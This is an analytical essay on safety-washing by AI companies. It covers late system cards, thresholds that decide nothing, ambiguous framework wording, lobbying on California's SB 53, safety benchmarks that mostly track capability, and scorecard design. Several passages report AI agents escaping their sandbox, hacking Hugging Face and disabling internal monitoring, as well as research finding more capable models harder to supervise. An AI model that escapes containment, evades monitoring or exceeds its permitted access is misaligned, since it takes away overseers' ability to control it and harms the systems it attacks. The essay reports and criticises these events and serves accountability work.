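A company can follow a grader's advice and still leave its models as dangerous as before. If its reputation improves anyway, that is safety-washing. The word is modelled on greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, though a commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people working on AI ethics. Scholl compared it to Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The oil company reportedly spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions of dollars on television advertisements about it.

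Six months later, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) listed ways an AI company might do the same. It could pick whatever kind of safety research was convenient, or use the word "safety" when it meant that its chatbot was polite and unbiased. It could also start a safety team and show it off to journalists, but give it little power. Vaintrob worried that people would work for or fund harmful companies under a false impression. Safety-washing also weakens a race to the top because, as in the two-firm illustration, a company could gain more by pretending to be careful than by being careful.

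### Telling it apart from real progress

To show that a company is safety-washing, we need evidence that its reputation for safety improved without a matching fall in risk. Comparing the risk before and after is not enough, because models keep getting more powerful. Suppose a new model would be four times as dangerous as the last one, but a filter halves the danger. The new model is still twice as dangerous as the last one, even though the filter works. The company can fairly take credit for the filter, but it would be safety-washing to advertise the new model as its safest yet.

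A measure can do some good and still be safety-washing. Scholl's example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that these signs help the environment slightly and that some of the people behind them sincerely care. The problem arises when a hotel gets a much greener reputation than its water savings justify. Catastrophic risk is harder to measure than water use, so whether an AI safeguard deserves its reputation is usually a matter of judgement.

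Intent is even harder to establish. Vaintrob mentions a Forbes classification of companies that mislead people about AI ethics, whether through ignorance, good intentions that slip, exaggeration or lying. A customer or grader gets the same false impression in each case, so it makes sense to leave intent out of the definition. Intent matters more when deciding whom to punish. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

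### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept a promise to publish test results, because they know when a model came out and whether a system card came with it. xAI released Grok 4 without a card despite its promise, and published one only in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first version was experimental, although the public was already using it.

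Publishing a card late doesn't make a model more dangerous, and both companies did eventually publish. But during the weeks when outsiders most needed the information, each company kept whatever credit it had earned for promising openness.

SB 53 has since made this harder. A large developer must now publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. Google's explanation might still partly hold, because the law does not count giving outsiders access to a model as a release if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it, but it would be difficult to describe a popular chatbot that way.

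### Thresholds that decide nothing

xAI also shows how a company can have thresholds that do little. For the risk of losing control of a model, the final version of its framework set a limit on dishonesty, which was that the model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Many models that lie far less often could still be dangerous, so the limit says little about whether people could control them.

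A stricter numerical limit would not help much without a procedure for acting on it, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not find such a procedure at xAI. The company also had no results on whether its models could do AI research.

The reviewers do not seem to have been fooled by xAI's framework. They gave it a D, only slightly above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published one. A grader that only checked whether a company had published a framework with thresholds would have given xAI full marks.

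### Wording that leaves the decision open

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High risk for cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

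OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card, which came out with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, thought the original wording was perfectly clear. (Encode's founder is one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers.)

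OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It may have interpreted its own framework correctly, and the model may have lacked that ability. But a grader who read the framework in January could easily have given OpenAI credit for a stricter promise than the one it later said it had made.

Companies' statements about pausing are even vaguer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such statement makes a pause conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that everyone can verify. The companies also have not said what would start a pause, what would end it, or who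 would decide.

These conditions are reasonable if pausing alone would achieve little, but they also let a company support a pause without immediately giving anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some of their own work without waiting for a joint agreement, which makes their statements more believable than they were when the Institute criticised them in July.

### Supporting regulation while opposing bills

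OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). Among other changes, it asked for better cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert told Fortune that OpenAI might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors.

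By then, legislators had already weakened SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep their risk assessments of internal models out of public view. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. It is not clear which company asked for which change, so we can't say how much OpenAI contributed.

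California's AI safety law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet that threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway.

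A company can sincerely want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly written, so opposing one bill is weak evidence of hypocrisy. A company that calls for regulation for years but opposes every bill that would burden it is more suspicious. To tell these companies apart, a grader would need to know which amendments each one had asked for, and companies rarely volunteer this.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

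A developer may be able to raise a safety score by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied how often this happens. They combined each model's results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely these scores tracked results on safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Results on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore pass off an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

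A company can look safer on tests of whether its model's confidence matches its accuracy just because the model gets more answers right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right half the time and always states 50% confidence. Its score is 0.5² = 0.25. Another model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the second scores much better because it is right more often.

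Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to focus on goals that can be separated from general capability. A grader could do something similar by comparing each model with others that are equally capable. Suppose model A scores 85 on a safety test where equally capable models usually score 80. Model B is more capable and scores 88, but models as capable as B usually score 92. B is still the safer choice for a customer, if the test measures something the customer cares about. But a scorecard meant to reward effort should favour A, because its developer did better than its peers while B's did worse.

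More recent work suggests that some kinds of safety get worse as models improve. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI research published in autumn 2026 found more capable models harder to supervise. A company's new model could therefore do better on an older safety benchmark while becoming harder to control. Tests of how often agents cheat may be less vulnerable to this problem, since a more capable agent is better both at doing the task honestly and at finding ways to cheat.

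### Making scorecards harder to fool

A scorecard can reward each of these tactics if it gives credit for the wrong thing.

| Tactic | What a careless grader rewards | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing system cards late | The promise to publish | Compare the dates of each model and its card |
| Setting thresholds that decide nothing | Having a threshold | Ask what the company did when a model crossed one |
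| Leaving the wording open | The strictest reading | Ask the company what it means, and publish its answer before the next release |
| Supporting regulation only in general | Public statements | Compare them with the amendments the company asks for |
| Relying on capability to raise safety scores | A rising score | Compare the model with equally capable ones |

Most of these checks still depend on what the company discloses. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project complains that companies write the standards they have to meet and check their own compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to combine the companies' expertise with government checks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies are supposed to verify those disclosures.

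So far, California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they do. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law that lets developers hire state-approved auditors but does not require them to. If someone later sues a company that passed an audit, the court can consider the audit but does not have to accept it as proof that the company took care. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for advice on making outside verification compulsory and placing auditors inside companies.

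Tests of released models don't cover what happens inside a company, a gap that Apollo Research described. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack claims that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments, though it includes them in the versions it releases.

### Promises made for show can still bind

Once a company has made a promise in public, its staff can use it in arguments with their managers, even if the managers made it only to look good. The best example of a promise that changed a company's work is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who works there, thinks the company's defence against jailbreaks would have been much weaker without it. But many of the people who wrote the policy presumably meant it, so this is good evidence that a public promise helps sincere people get things done, and weaker evidence that an insincere promise would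 have the same effect.

Critics can also quote a company's promises against it. OpenAI had to explain itself over GPT-5.3-Codex because the Midas Project could point to a passage in OpenAI's framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own safety plan and then have to follow it. A company with no framework would have avoided this embarrassment, though a large enough company would now be breaking the law by not having one.

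SB 53 has also turned some old promises into legal duties. Several companies wrote frameworks when nobody could enforce them, but a large developer must now comply with its own. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

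Even the maximum fine of $1 million would hardly hurt the leading companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might do more damage than the fine.

#### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. It did subpoena OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the autumn, and said it was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

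On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of something close to safety-washing. Bonta claims that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told Boone that every major AI developer has found similar problems and that the lawsuit appears to single it out. The court has not yet ruled on the accusations.

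Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost much more than either penalty.

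Four nonprofits had filed a broader lawsuit under the same unfair competition law a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. It uses their warnings about catastrophe to argue that the companies know they cannot control what they are building. A company that talks about danger partly to look responsible may therefore have its statements used against it in court.

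### When strict grading makes companies promise less

Penalties for broken promises can also discourage companies from making promises they might have kept. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points for a firm promise that a company keeps, deducts 10 for one it breaks, and gives 0 if it makes none. A company with a 70% chance of finishing a safeguard on time can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points from promising it. If the penalty is 40 points instead, the company can expect 7 − 12 = −5 points and would do better to make no promise.

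The smaller penalty is enough to deter a company that is bluffing. With only a 10% chance of keeping its promise, it would expect 1 − 9 = −8 points. So a moderate penalty can discourage empty promises without discouraging sincere promises to do something difficult. But the grader also has to give few points for vague promises. If "we may introduce this safeguard" earned 5 points at no risk, the company with the 70% chance would choose that over a firm promise that earns an expected 4 points.

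A company can also look safer by disclosing less. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and less than four months later the state sued. Bonta also used the company's own reports in his case, including its admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. A cautious lawyer at one of those developers might now advise saying as little as possible.

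But part of Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little. It had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. If courts punish companies for hiding incidents but not for reporting them, the lawsuit could encourage disclosure. Graders can help by giving a company that reports an incident a better mark than one whose incident comes out only through a leak or a lawsuit.

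Requiring the same disclosures from every developer would be fairer still. SB 53 partly does this by requiring regular reports to the state that cover models developers use internally, but those reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the state will also publish a yearly report on serious incidents, but without company names, so graders won't be able to use it to compare developers.
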